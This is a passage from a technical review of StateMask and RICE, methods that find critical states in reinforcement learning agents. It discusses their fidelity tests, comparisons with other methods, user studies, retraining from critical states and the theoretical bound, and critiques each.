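The relative error also depends on where the reward scale has its zero. An agent that wins and loses equally often has a return near 0, so even a small gap would give a very large relative error. In Pendulum, returns run from about −1,200 to 0, and an error of 5.56 per cent is a gap of 8 points, less than 1 per cent of that range.

It makes more sense to divide by how much the agent's choices are worth, which is the difference between its return and that of an agent whose every action the mask replaces:

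$$\frac{\eta(\pi) - \eta(\bar\pi)}{\eta(\pi) - \eta(\text{all replaced})}.$$

Suppose the target agent earns 100 and the masked agent 95, a relative error of 5 per cent. If the fully random agent earns 0, the masked agent has lost 5 per cent of what the target agent's choices contribute. If the fully random agent earns 94, the masked agent has lost 83 per cent. Measuring the loss this way also keeps the sign, so it shows whether the masked agent plays better or worse than the target agent.

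### How many episodes the check needs

StateMask's errors are probably less precise than they look. The Pong agent won 90.6 per cent of its points. If each agent played 500 new episodes in every repetition, luck alone should change the relative error by about a percentage point between repetitions. Cheng and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.03 points, so the three repetitions probably shared the same random conditions. It makes sense to give the target agent and the masked agent the same conditions, because this removes much of the luck from the comparison. But if every repetition reuses those conditions, the standard deviation doesn't measure how much the error would vary across new episodes.

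If the episodes are independent and the agent wins 90% of them, 500 episodes per agent give a margin of error of about 3.7 percentage points on the difference in win rates. Narrowing it to 2 points takes about 1,700 episodes per agent.

The check should also use the mask in the same form as it will be used later. During training, the mask decides at random whether to keep each action, so a mask that keeps every action with probability 0.6 replaces about 40 per cent of them. If the user then applies a cut-off of 0.5 and treats every state above it as critical, the same mask replaces nothing. The two versions have different mask ratios and may have very different returns, so a good result for one doesn't show that the other is faithful.

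### The fidelity test

The second check comes from EDGE, the method that fits a model to recorded episodes. In StateMask's version it works as follows:

1. Record an episode of the target agent and compute an importance score for each of its $L$ steps.
2. Take the top $K$ per cent of steps and find the longest unbroken run among them. Call its length $l$.
3. Start the episode again and replay the recorded actions up to the beginning of that run.
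4. Take random actions for $l$ steps.
5. Let the target agent finish the episode, and record how much the reward has changed. Call the change $d$.

The fidelity score compares the size of the change with the length of the run:

$$\text{fidelity} = \log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}} - \log\frac{l}{L},$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the largest change the game allows. Suppose a Pong rally lasts 200 steps, the run is 20 steps long, and randomising it causes half the maximal change. The score is then $\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.1 = \ln 5$, or about 1.61. A score of 0 means that a tenth of the episode accounts for a tenth of the maximal change, so the run was nothing special. (In EDGE a *lower* score was better. Cheng and colleagues reversed the sign.)

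The highest possible score is $-\ln(l/L)$, which is 2.30 for a tenth of the episode and 0.92 for four tenths. For this reason alone, scores tend to fall as $K$ grows, so a score at 10 per cent can't be meaningfully compared with one at 40 per cent. Within one task, the choice of $d_{\max}$ doesn't affect comparisons between methods, because it shifts every method's score by the same amount. But it makes scores from different tasks hard to compare, especially where the reward has no obvious upper limit.

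### Two versions with different results

The longest run differs in length between explanation methods. If a method scatters its top 20 steps at random over a 200-step episode, its longest run will usually be only two steps. If randomising those two steps causes 5 per cent of the maximal change, the score is $\ln(0.05/0.01)$, again 1.61, the same as for the mask whose 20-step run caused ten times as much change. Short runs have an advantage in games like Pong, because the agent can lose the point only once, however many random actions follow.

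RICE avoids this by fixing the length in advance. Cheng and colleagues slide a window of $l$ steps along the episode and choose the position with the highest average importance, so every method randomises a stretch of the same length.

The two versions can disagree completely about the same mask. Take an episode of ten steps with these importance scores, constructed for illustration:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
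|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With $K$ at 40 per cent, the top steps are 2, 4, 7 and 8, and the longest run is steps 7 and 8. A window of four steps has its highest average over steps 2 to 5. Suppose a random action at step 2 loses the game, while random actions at steps 7 and 8 cause only a tenth of the maximum change. StateMask's version, which uses the longest run, gives $\ln(0.1/0.2) = -0.69$, lower than an unremarkable run would score. RICE's version, which uses the window, gives $\ln(1/0.4) = 0.92$, the highest possible score. Scores from the two papers are therefore not interchangeable, and a fixed window is the better choice for a new test.

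### What the comparisons found

Cheng and colleagues explained 500 episodes per game with StateMask, EDGE and two value-based scores, at $K$ = 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent. StateMask had the highest average fidelity in all ten games at every $K$, and also for the four deliberately weak agents. The results appear only as bar charts, so readers have to estimate the size of the lead by eye. StateMask's lead over EDGE was large in DouDizhu and StarCraft II, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to EDGE's difficulty with long episodes. They suggest that the value-based scores did badly because a value function gives similar values to neighbouring states, which makes the states hard to rank.

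Value-max, one of the two value-based baselines, is weaker than its name implies. The paper attributes it to Amir and Amir and to Huang and colleagues, but describes it as scoring a state by its value $V(s)$. Both of those earlier papers score a state by *differences* between the values of its actions. Huang and colleagues also explain how to estimate the action-values when only $V$ is available, by trying each action for one step. A high value doesn't make a state critical, so beating Value-max is weak evidence that the method would beat the scores people would actually use.

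The other baseline, the lazy gap, is a fairer comparison because it compares action-values. But the agents in at least four games (Pong, You-Shall-Not-Pass, Tic-Tac-Toe and Breakthrough) did not supply action-values, so Cheng and colleagues had to approximate them. Part of StateMask's lead in those games may come from approximation errors. Someone whose agent has accurate action-values should rerun the comparison before assuming that the mask will do better.

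RICE added random selection as a control, which StateMask's comparison lacked. Both kinds of mask beat it in all eight applications, though Cheng and colleagues again show the results only in charts. Because the windows are equal in length, the masks' lead can't come from shorter runs, so it is probably the most solid fidelity result in either paper, although beating random selection is a weak test.

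### Finding the best possible stretch

Random selection shows how bad a choice of window could be. One could also measure how good a choice could be, though neither paper does. Grushin and colleagues define true criticality as the expected loss from $n$ random actions in a row. If $n$ is the window length, this is the average signed change that the fidelity test measures, so one can try every window in an episode and find the one where random actions change the return most.

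A 20-step window has 181 possible starting points in a 200-step episode. Running 30 trials for each takes 5,430 partial episodes, which is feasible for a handful of episodes in a fast simulator. The highest of 181 noisy averages will usually overestimate its true value, so the window with the highest average needs to be confirmed with a new set of trials.

Suppose randomizing the agent's actions in the best window lowers its reward by 0.6 on average, and doing so in the mask's window lowers it by 0.5. The mask has then picked a window nearly as important as the best one. If the drop for the best window is only 0.05, no short stretch of this episode matters much, so a low fidelity score doesn't mean the mask chose badly.

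### Whether the test favours the mask

Training and the fidelity test both replace the agent's actions with random ones, so the test may give this method an unfair advantage over one that learned from values or recordings.

One reply is that random actions are part of what "critical" means here. Huang and colleagues, who weren't proposing a mask, define critical states as those where acting randomly is much worse than acting optimally. Under that definition, the test measures the right thing, and a method that directly learns which states are critical deserves its advantage. But the definition doesn't suit every purpose. For example, a driver who freezes repeats the last action rather than acting randomly, and Pouget and colleagues got very different results on Pong when the replacement repeated the previous action. Running the fidelity test again with another replacement shows whether the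 mask's ranking depends on uniformly random actions.

The training and the test also differ more than the objection allows. In training, the mask learns which actions it can replace *together*, and it continues to replace actions after a critical state. The test randomises one stretch of an otherwise normal episode. This difference makes a perfect mask fail the test in the example of the agent with two tries. The mask keeps one try, replaces the other and preserves the full return. If the test randomises only the try with the higher score, the agent succeeds with the other one and the reward doesn't change. So if a mask preserves the return at a high mask ratio but has poor fidelity, the agent may have more than one way to succeed.

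### Problems with the score itself

If randomising the stretch leaves the reward unchanged, $d$ is zero and its logarithm is undefined. This must happen often in games that end in a win or a loss, unless discounting turns a small change in the episode's length into a small change in reward. Cheng and colleagues average the scores of 500 episodes but don't explain how they treat zeros. A common fix is to add a tiny constant to $|d|/d_{\max}$, but the average score then depends on the constant. Suppose random actions flip the result in 90 per cent of episodes and do nothing in the rest. Leaving out the term for length, the average logarithm is about −0.69 with a constant of 0.001 and −1.38 with 0.000001. Averaging the changes before taking the logarithm gives −0.11 and needs no constant.

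The absolute value also hides the difference between a stretch where random actions lose the game and one where they win it. Someone looking for mistakes wants to find both kinds but needs to tell them apart, so the signed average should appear next to the absolute one.

Because the fidelity score uses the absolute change in reward, chance differences also raise it. If an agent wins nine games in ten, two independent games differ in their result 18 per cent of the time, so a stretch covering a tenth of the episode can score $\ln(0.18/0.1) = 0.59$ even if none of its actions mattered. One can measure this effect by replaying the episode to the start of the stretch and letting the target agent continue without random actions. A real effect has to exceed the resulting change in reward. Chance raises the scores of all methods, including random selection, so it doesn't explain why the masks did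 better in RICE.

The replay has to be exact. If the environment or the opponent behaves differently the second time, the recorded actions lead to a different state, and the random actions no longer occur at the moment the mask selected. Restoring a saved simulator state avoids this.

### Evidence from other groups

StateMask and RICE share four authors. Three of StateMask's six authors also worked on EDGE, which supplied both the fidelity test and one of the baselines, so they presumably knew how to run EDGE properly. But the test, the two mask methods and the main competitor all come from one circle of researchers, so results from outside that circle are stronger evidence.

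Maliha and Hougen, who belong to neither team, used StateMask as a baseline for MAGIC-MASK. They randomised the agent's actions at the steps each method marked as critical and measured how much reward the agent lost, averaged over three runs.

| Environment | StateMask | EDGE | Lazy gap | Value-max | MAGIC-MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect 4 | 11.6% | 12.7% | 14.9% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Pong | 12.4% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 10.5% | 15.1% |
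| DouDizhu | 11.9% | 13.4% | 14.7% | 10.1% | 15.7% |
| Highway driving | 12.1% | 13.2% | 11.8% | 10.2% | 15.0% |

A larger loss should mean that the method found more important steps. EDGE beats StateMask in all four environments, and the lazy gap beats it in two. This contradicts StateMask's own comparison, most clearly in DouDizhu, where EDGE did particularly badly in that comparison.

There are good reasons not to rely on these numbers. Maliha and Hougen trained separate agents for the different methods, with different final rewards, so the percentages apparently refer to different agents. The comparison also doesn't correct for how many steps each method marked, and marking more steps would usually reduce the reward more. Maliha and Hougen first write that a larger drop is better, but then praise MAGIC-MASK for having the smallest drops, when it actually has the largest. Each baseline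 also has exactly the same KL divergence between the original and the perturbed policy in all four environments, which would be a strange coincidence for tasks as different as Pong and a card game.

The fidelity tests that Chen and colleagues ran for EMAI also leave the question open, because they concern which agent in a team matters at a given moment, not which moments matter for one agent. Neither set of results supports or refutes the claim that StateMask has higher fidelity than EDGE and the value-based scores, so anyone who relies on a mask should test it on their own agent.

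### Accepting a mask

Fidelity scores don't measure whether a second mask would mark the same steps. Both papers repeat their experiments three times and report how much the average score varied, but two masks can have the same score and keep different actions, as with the two tries. A direct test would be to train several masks and compare the top tenth of steps from each on the same recordings. If two rankings were unrelated, about 10 per cent of the steps in one top tenth would also be in the other by chance.

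A mask is ready to use if it gets through the following checks, which start with the cheapest:

1. **Try a task with a known answer.** Train a mask on the three-decision example with RICE's objective, a bonus of 0.05 and a draw that excludes the agent's own action. It should replace the first decision and keep the other two. If it doesn't, there is a bug, or the scores have the opposite meaning from the one expected.
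2. **Measure the return and the mask ratio together.** Decide beforehand how much of the agent's advantage over random play the mask may lose. Use new episodes, and give the target agent and the masked agent the same random conditions.
3. **Compare with a random mask.** At the same mask ratio, the trained mask should preserve clearly more of the return.
4. **Run the fidelity test with a fixed window.** Report the average change in reward, both signed and absolute. It should exceed the change from a randomly placed window and the change from a replay without random actions. For a few episodes, find the best window as well.
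5. **Change the replacement action.** Repeat the fidelity test with an action that resembles a realistic failure, such as repeating the previous one. If the result collapses, the mask is valid only for random actions.
6. **Train at least two more masks.** Trust the steps that all of them mark. Where they disagree, check whether the agent has several ways to succeed by randomising the disputed steps one at a time and then together.

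## Reading what the masks show about behaviour

A mask that passes these checks gives every step of an episode an importance score. To draw a conclusion about the agent from these scores, one can plot them and compare episodes that ended differently. One can then test the conclusion by changing the agent's action at a marked step.

### From scores to a statement

The most useful plot shows the importance score over one episode, with the agent's action and the reward at each step underneath. In Pong, the score should rise each time the ball comes towards the agent's paddle and fall once the agent has hit it. One should then describe what the high-scoring steps have in common, precisely enough for a program to check, for example "the ball is in the right-hand third of the screen and moving right". On new episodes, one can count how many high-scoring steps fit the description and how many low-scoring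 steps fit it too. The second count matters because a description as loose as "the ball is in play" fits every high-scoring step. A few of the plots should come from the masked agent, since a mask can depend on states that the target agent never reaches alone, as in the example with two tries.

The mask network receives only the current state, so it gives a position in Pong the same score whether the agent goes on to win or lose the point. A high score in a lost episode therefore doesn't mean that the step caused the loss. Comparing the agent's actions at high-scoring steps in lost episodes with its actions at similar steps in won ones can help find the cause. If the agent moved up in the lost episodes and down in the won ones, moving up may have caused the losses. If it did the same in both, the cause is probably something else, perhaps a later step or luck.

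The suspicion can be tested by restoring the state at the marked step, forcing a particular alternative action, and letting the target agent finish the episode. The control is the same procedure with the agent's own action. Suppose a weak Pong agent moves up at the marked step and wins 20 of 100 continuations, but wins 85 of 100 when forced to move down. The difference is 65 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11. This supports the claim that the agent moves up in this position and that moving down would usually win the point. The mask alone supports only the weaker claim that random actions in positions like this change the result.

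The alternative action has to continue for several steps if a single step is too short to make a difference. If the agent and the game are both deterministic, 100 continuations from one state will be identical, so the test needs 100 similar states from different episodes.

Even a successful test may reveal little about how the agent plays in general. Cheng and colleagues tried an older repair method from EDGE. It replays lost episodes up to the marked steps, searches there for winning actions, and stores them in a lookup table for the agent to use. With StateMask's marks, the table raised the win rate by 0.25 percentage points in You-Shall-Not-Pass and not at all in Kick-And-Defend. Actions that would have won the lost games apparently seldom applied to new ones.

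### What StateMask marked in ten games

Cheng and colleagues visualised episodes from all ten of their games and explained why the high-scoring steps made sense.

| Game | Steps with high scores | Reason that Cheng and colleagues give |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The ball approaches the agent's paddle | A wrong move misses the ball |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | The runner slips past the blocker | The blocker could knock the runner over |
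| Kick-And-Defend | The kicker shoots | Direction and power decide the shot, and the kicker can't affect the ball afterwards |
| CartPole | The pole leans far to either side | Without a correction, it falls |
| Pendulum | The pendulum is nearly upright | Stopping it there takes careful control |
| StarCraft II | The early build order | Success depends on getting it right early |
| Connect 4 | The opening move and the last two | The centre column is a strong opening, and the last two moves secure the win |
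| Tic-Tac-Toe | The last move | It wins, and a wrong move would let the opponent win |
| Breakthrough | The last four moves | The agent gives up one piece so that another can reach the far side |
| DouDizhu | Playing a 2, and the final play | With the highest card still in hand, the agent is sure to lead the next round; the final play empties its hand |

CartPole and Pendulum both involve balancing something upright, but a large angle is critical in the first and unimportant in the second. This is because a CartPole episode ends once the pole tips too far, so a wrong push at a large angle can end it. The pendulum starts in a random position and has to swing up, and the episode doesn't end if it hangs down for longer. One wrong torque near the bottom probably loses little time, whereas near the top it can send the pendulum round again. A description of critical states that is right for one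 task may therefore be backwards for a similar one.

In StarCraft II, the players gather resources, build an army and try to destroy each other's base. The mask gave high scores to the first few steps, when the agent produced workers and put up the buildings it needed for an early attack. The final assault on the enemy base had low scores, although a spectator would probably consider it decisive. By then the enemy's army was gone, and units attack without orders, so the agent would have won even if it had done nothing.

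StarCraft II is better evidence for the method than most of the other cases, because the simple rule "the last move matters" would have picked the wrong steps there. In Connect 4, Tic-Tac-Toe, Breakthrough and DouDizhu, the marked steps include the winning move, which that rule would also have picked.

The visualised episodes are also few, only one in most games, and Cheng and colleagues interpreted them after seeing the marks. People are good at finding reasons for whatever a display highlights, as Atrey and colleagues argued about saliency maps. If the mask had marked the middle of the Connect 4 game, someone could have explained that the agent was setting up its winning line there. A simple control is to show a colleague some episodes with the mask's marks and others with marks at random steps, and ask for an explanation of each. If the explanations for both kinds of marks sound equally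 convincing, they aren't evidence for the mask.

### Mistakes by weaker agents

Cheng and colleagues also visualised a lost episode for each of the four weak agents they used to compare matching with maximising. In Pong, the mask's score was highest when the ball was approaching, just as it had been for the strong agent. The weak agent moved its paddle too far up and missed, but the marks alone do not show this.

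In the lost Connect 4 game, the mask marked the agent's second-to-last move. The agent dropped its piece into the seventh column, when the second column would have given it a chance to win. After that, every possible last move lost, so the last move was unimportant even though the position was as bad as it could be. In the won game, the last two moves were both critical because a wrong move could still have prevented the win.

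If all seven columns were open and only the second could save the game, a random replacement for the agent's mistaken move would pick it one time in six, so the expected gain from a random move is small even though the right move would gain a lot. A mask can therefore rank a serious mistake below a harmless-looking step if the mistake has only one good alternative.

The Kick-And-Defend mask marked the moment the kicker touched the ball. According to Cheng and colleagues, the kicker's position and approach gave it a poor angle, and the defender easily intercepted the shot. But the kicker chose its approach before it reached the ball, so the error may have come earlier than the marked step.

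In Breakthrough, the mask marked the fifth- and fourth-to-last moves. The agent first failed to capture a white piece and then lost its most advanced piece. For all four games, Cheng and colleagues suggest that another action could have changed the outcome, but they don't report playing out the alternatives. Their readings are plausible, and the test with forced actions would show whether they are right.

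A mask can also mark a decision made some time before its consequences. In the driving collision from RICE, the change across two lanes got the highest score, rather than the moments just before the crash, when it may have been too late for any action to help.

### A reward that paid repeatedly for the same progress

A mask helped Cheng and colleagues find a fault in RICE's malware task, where the agent alters a file until a detector misses it. In one episode, the agent chose the same action several times in a row. The action earned a similar reward each time, but only its first use had a high importance score.

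Unimportant steps could still earn reward because each reward was the detector's initial score for the file minus its current score. Suppose the first action lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.7 and repeating it nine times changes nothing. Each of the ten steps then earns 0.2, for a total of 2.0 from a single improvement. If the reward were instead the drop in score since the previous step, the first action would earn 0.2 and the repetitions would earn nothing.

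Cheng and colleagues made the reward depend only on successive states. They also multiplied the intermediate rewards by three, because many had been so close to zero that the agent could learn little from them. A new agent, trained for 100 epochs with the same settings, succeeded in 72.0 per cent of runs, compared with 42.2 per cent under the old reward.

This is a large improvement, even allowing for the variation between agents. Another agent in the paper that trained for 100 epochs on the old reward had a success rate of 33.8 per cent, so results differed by several points, but not by 30. Because Cheng and colleagues made both changes at once, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. They looked at the reward partly because of the mask and partly because further training with PPO had helped less than they expected.

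The comparison is easy to repeat for other agents, since the plot described above shows reward and importance together. When a step has high reward and low importance, the agent gets the reward almost regardless of its action. This is often harmless. CartPole, for example, gives a reward of 1 for every step that the pole stays up, including those where any push would keep it up. But if an agent keeps repeating one action during high-reward, low-importance steps, the code that computes the reward is worth reading.

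### What people get from highlighted steps

Cheng and colleagues ran a user study to find out whether people agree with the marks. They recruited 41 participants who were easy to reach. About 29 per cent were experts in explainable reinforcement learning or had published on it, and 20 per cent had never heard of it. The participants watched videos from one game, Kick-And-Defend, in which StateMask, EDGE, Value-max and the lazy gap had each highlighted the steps they ranked as critical. They then picked the explanation that best matched their intuition. Of the participants, 71 per cent chose StateMask for a near-optimal agent and 59 per cent chose it for a weaker one.

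Both figures are well above the 25 per cent expected if people had picked among the four methods at random. Cheng and colleagues conclude that StateMask helps users understand an agent's policy, but the study measured agreement with intuition, not understanding. Someone who already believes that the shot decides a penalty will prefer highlights on the shot, whatever the result depends on for this kicker. A mask is most informative when it contradicts what people expect, as in the StarCraft II assault, but it would score worse in a study of this kind for doing so.

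A more demanding study would ask participants questions that have a right answer. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) has people read an explanation in words and predict what the agent will do next. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which people tried to recognise the causes of an agent's failures, 37 of them with explanations and 33 without. Either design would work for mask highlights.

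Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) came closer to testing critical states as a way to find faults in *ASQ-IT*. They built a simulated car with a hidden fault. The car drove normally until it was in the second lane and above another car on the screen, and from then on it tried to crash. Thirteen graduate students had to identify this trigger. Five watched up to 40 clips that the HIGHLIGHTS method had ranked by importance. The other eight used a search tool that returns clips matching a description, such as "starts in lane 2".

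Only one of the five people who watched highlights gave the exact trigger as the final answer, compared with four of the eight who could search. On a scale from 0 to 3, the highlights group averaged 1.4 and the search group 1.88. The groups are far too small to show that one tool is better. Four of the five who watched highlights had named the right trigger earlier, after seeing two clips that showed the fault, but three of them then gave it up for a broader answer that was only partly right. They had no way to look for counterexamples, and the highlights tended to show the car close to a crash but did not always include the event that set it off.

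A mask would not necessarily have helped them more. Once the fault is active, the car steers towards other cars, so random actions would often be an improvement and a matching mask should mark those steps. The trigger comes earlier, and the mask may not mark it, because the agent's action at that moment may make no difference. The mask may not even distinguish steps where the fault is active from steps where it isn't, because the traffic can look the same before and after the trigger. For faults like this, one can search backwards from the marked steps, listing the situations that came up shortly before them in failed episodes and checking whether the same situations also occur in episodes that went well.

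People also need help judging whether a changed agent is better than the old one. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), participants corrected an agent in a small grid world, then compared it with an updated version. They were better at telling whether the update had helped when they saw both versions on the board where the two versions' scores differed most. Seeing this comparison counteracted a tendency to assume that feedback always improves an agent. The study didn't use critical states, but it suggests that someone who has repaired an agent should show where the old and new versions differ, in addition to the steps that a mask marks.

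### What the scores leave open

A high score shows that random actions would change the result, but not why. Cheng and colleagues explain the critical opening move in Connect 4 by the known advantage of starting in the centre. Another possible reason is that the agent trained mostly on games that began this way and plays worse from unfamiliar positions. To test this, one could play random opening moves and let a strong Connect 4 program finish the games instead of the agent. If the program wins as often as it does after a centre opening, the agent's inexperience with other openings was probably the reason.

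The mask also doesn't show what the agent's network represents. Suppose two Pong agents move their paddles in exactly the same way, but one follows the ball and the other copies the opponent's paddle, which usually follows the ball too. Training a mask uses only the agent's actions and the resulting rewards, so the masks wouldn't help to tell these agents apart. A saliency map might, by highlighting the ball for one agent and the opponent's paddle for the other.

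For the same reason, it is wrong to say that the agent "knows" a marked state is important. If the agent has action-values, one can compare them with the mask. If the agent gives all actions nearly the same value in a marked state, it may be underestimating that state's importance. The mask could also be wrong, so the state is worth testing with forced actions.

A high score also doesn't mean that the agent has anything left to learn in that state. In RICE, Cheng and colleagues point out that the agent may already have found the best action there. Low scores can mislead too, because a matching mask may replace two important actions whose effects cancel out. If an agent is bad enough, its scores may not mean anything. Cheng and colleagues trained an agent for a million steps in Mountain Car, where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, but it still often got stuck at the start, and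 they concluded that explanations for such an agent are not meaningful.

Finally, a list of critical states doesn't describe the agent's strategy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another kind of summary, by Sreedharan and colleagues, that lists the milestones an agent tries to reach. A critical state may be a milestone, like a finished building in StarCraft II, or a danger, like a pole about to fall. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that showing people the states themselves may not be ideal, and they leave it to future work to turn the states into strategies people can understand.

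## Using critical states to test and retrain the agent

A developer can use the list of critical states even without a description of the agent's strategy. They can disturb the agent in those states to test how fragile it is, and give it extra training there, which may improve it.

### Disturbing the agent at a few steps

In StateMask, Cheng and colleagues perturbed agents at the 10, 20 or 30 per cent of steps that an explanation method ranked highest and measured how far their win rates fell. They ran each test over 500 episodes and repeated it three times. The table gives the loss in percentage points for StateMask's ranking and for the most damaging of three baselines (EDGE, Value-max and the lazy gap).

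| Game | StateMask, 10% of steps | Best baseline, 10% | StateMask, 30% of steps | Best baseline, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 84.90 | 63.04 | 86.90 | 71.07 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 35.93 | 28.87 | 61.93 | 61.93 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 28.37 | 28.33 | 74.10 | 74.30 |
| StarCraft II | 83.00 | 77.33 | 97.00 | 97.00 |
| Connect 4 | 35.37 | 33.33 | 85.50 | 82.70 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 17.24 | 8.07 | 42.85 | 25.12 |
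| Breakthrough | 88.73 | 18.90 | 98.33 | 42.67 |
| DouDizhu | 29.94 | 25.20 | 34.54 | 32.67 |

At 10 per cent, StateMask's ranking reduced performance the most in every game, including CartPole and Pendulum, where the measure was reward instead of wins. In Kick-And-Defend, Connect 4 and StarCraft II, however, its lead was smaller than the spread between repetitions.

At 30 per cent, the lead disappears in three games, probably because the agent has almost no wins left to lose. The StarCraft II agent, for example, loses 97 points under all four rankings. Testing a small share of steps therefore separates good rankings from bad ones better than testing a large share.

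Value-max can rank steps that matter little above steps that matter more. In Pong, the agent lost 0.40 points at 10 per cent of steps, 7.06 at 20 per cent and 70.13 at 30 per cent. At the steps Value-max ranked first, the agent had probably already won the point.

The test has no control with randomly chosen steps, so it compares the rankings with each other but doesn't show how much of the damage any disturbance of that length would have caused. Like the fidelity test, it interferes with the top-ranked steps, so it adds little independent evidence that the mask is faithful. Its practical use is to show a developer how many bad steps the agent can survive.

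### Restarting from the critical states

To retrain an agent, Cheng and colleagues record some of its episodes and find the run of steps that matters most in each one. They replay each episode up to the start of that run, then continue training from there to the end of the game. This gives an agent more practice in difficult positions that it rarely reaches.

The gains below are in percentage points of win rate, with standard deviations over three repetitions in brackets. The weak agents are those from StateMask's comparison of matching and maximising.

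| Game | Strong agent, StateMask | Strong agent, best baseline | Weak agent, StateMask | Weak agent, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | +1.87 (0.12) | +1.47 (0.12) | +13.60 (1.22) | +12.00 (1.24) |
| Kick-And-Defend | +1.37 (0.12) | +1.03 (0.12) | +10.26 (0.62) | +8.43 (0.24) |
| Connect 4 | +2.40 (0.20) | +2.00 (0.00) | +37.60 (1.66) | +36.20 (2.20) |
| Breakthrough | Not retrained | Not retrained | +69.00 (3.07) | +68.80 (3.26) |

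The Pong agent was already strong, winning 90.6 per cent of its points, so it had little room to improve. A gain of 1.87 percentage points removes about a fifth of its losses. Chance alone could produce a difference of about two percentage points between two win rates measured over 1,500 independent games each, though the repetitions may again have shared their random conditions and so not been independent.

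The weak agents improved much more, though the choice of restart states seems to have made little difference. In Breakthrough, the three baselines gained between 65.80 and 68.80 points, almost as much as StateMask. Most of these agents were only half-trained, and half-trained agents usually improve with more training. Cheng and colleagues did not include continued training alone as a control in StateMask, so the large gains don't show that critical states were responsible.

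### How RICE retrains an agent

RICE keeps the restarts and adds two things: a share of ordinary episodes, and a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Cheng and colleagues repeat the following steps:

1. With probability $p$, let the original agent play an episode, score every state with the mask, and reset the simulator to the state with the highest score. Otherwise, begin at an ordinary starting state.
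2. Let the agent in training play on from there.
3. Add a novelty bonus to the reward at each step.
4. Update the agent with PPO.

The bonus comes from *random network distillation*, which uses two neural networks. The first, $f$, has random weights that never change. The second, $\hat f$, learns to reproduce the first one's output on the states that the agent visits. Its predictions are accurate for familiar states and poor for new ones, so the error can serve as a measure of novelty:

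$$R'(s_t,a_t) = R(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\big\|f(s_{t+1}) - \hat f(s_{t+1})\big\|^2.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus, not StateMask's Lagrange multiplier. The bonus shrinks as the agent explores, so the task's own reward comes to determine what the agent learns. Without the bonus, an agent that has learned a mediocre behavior may repeat it from every restart.

Cheng and colleagues used $p$ of 0.25 or 0.5 and $\lambda$ of 0.001 or 0.01, depending on the task. Performance was low when episodes all began at ordinary starting states or all began at critical states. Any positive $\lambda$ helped, and its exact value mattered less.

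The paper's listing uses $\pi$ for both the original agent and the one in training. An implementation should keep a frozen copy of the original for step 1, because the mask's scores apply to that agent. The scores can also go out of date. Once the agent has learned to handle a critical state, its remaining mistakes may occur in other states, and finding them would require a new mask.

Unlike mask training, step 1 needs a simulator that can jump to a chosen state. If the simulator can't do this and randomness makes exact replay unreliable, Cheng and colleagues suggest training the agent to reach the critical state through a series of intermediate goals, though they did not test this.

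### The bound on the remaining gap

Cheng and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for restarting from critical states. It is an upper bound on how far the retrained policy $\pi'$ can remain below the optimal policy $\pi^*$. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of states from which training starts, and $d^{\pi^*}$ the distribution of states that the optimal policy visits, with later visits discounted. Suppose that the best single change of action would gain less than $\epsilon$ on average over the states that $\pi'$ visits from those starts. Then

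$$\eta(\pi^*) - \eta(\pi') \le \frac{\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s \frac{d^{\pi^*}(s)}{\mu(s)}.$$

The proof again uses the performance difference lemma, which expresses the gap as an average of the advantages of the optimal actions over those of $\pi'$, taken over the states the optimal policy visits. Since $\epsilon$ bounds these advantages only over the states visited in training, the ratio is needed to extend the bound to the states the optimal policy visits. The ratio is large if the optimal policy often visits a state from which training rarely starts. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from the lemma. The other appears because a state's share of the discounted visits in training is only guaranteed to be at least $1-\gamma$ times the probability of starting there.

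Critical states enter through the starting distribution

$$\mu(s) = \beta\, d^{\hat\pi}(s) + (1-\beta)\,\rho(s),$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of ordinary starts, $\beta$ the share of restarts, and $\hat\pi$ a supposedly better policy whose states the mask picks out. Leaving out the ordinary starts gives the final version:

$$\eta(\pi^*) - \eta(\pi') \le \frac{\epsilon}{\beta(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s \frac{d^{\pi^*}(s)}{d^{\hat\pi}(s)}.$$

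The theorem as printed absorbs $1/\beta$ into a constant. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the factor in front of the ratio is $40{,}000\,\epsilon$, and the ratio is never below 1. In a game where returns lie between 0 and 1, the bound therefore rules nothing out unless $\epsilon$ is below 0.000025. The bound is also lowest at $\beta = 1$, which means starting only from critical states, but this setting did badly in the experiments.

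Even a loose bound could help compare two ways of choosing restart states. Cheng and colleagues' comparison relies on two claims. The first is that picking states with the mask amounts to sampling from a better policy than the agent's own. The second is that a better policy covers the optimal policy's states better.

They argue for the first claim by treating importance as proportional to the action-value minus the average over actions, and that difference as proportional to the action-value itself. The second step ranks two actions in the same state correctly, because the average is the same for both, but it can rank actions in different states wrongly. When the ball has just passed the opponent's paddle in Pong, for example, every action has a high value and none of them matters. The method has to compare states to choose where to restart, which is where the assumption fails.

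The supposedly better policy also turns out to be the old one. The mask gives each state a single score $w(s)$. Weighting the agent's visits by this score multiplies the frequency of every action in the state by the same factor, which cancels:

$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{d^\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,w(s)}{d^\pi(s)\,w(s)} = \pi(a \mid s).$$

A score that is the same for all actions in a state gives the better ones no advantage, although Cheng and colleagues argue that the mask implicitly takes the agent's action into account.

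They checked the second claim in a problem with two states, where more time in the good state always means less time in the bad one. The claim can fail with three states. Suppose an agent picks one of three rooms, with rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1. A policy that picks at random gets an average reward of 0.53 and visits the best room a third of the time, so the ratio for that room is 3. A policy that always picks the second room gets a higher reward, 0.6, but never visits the best room, so the ratio is infinite.

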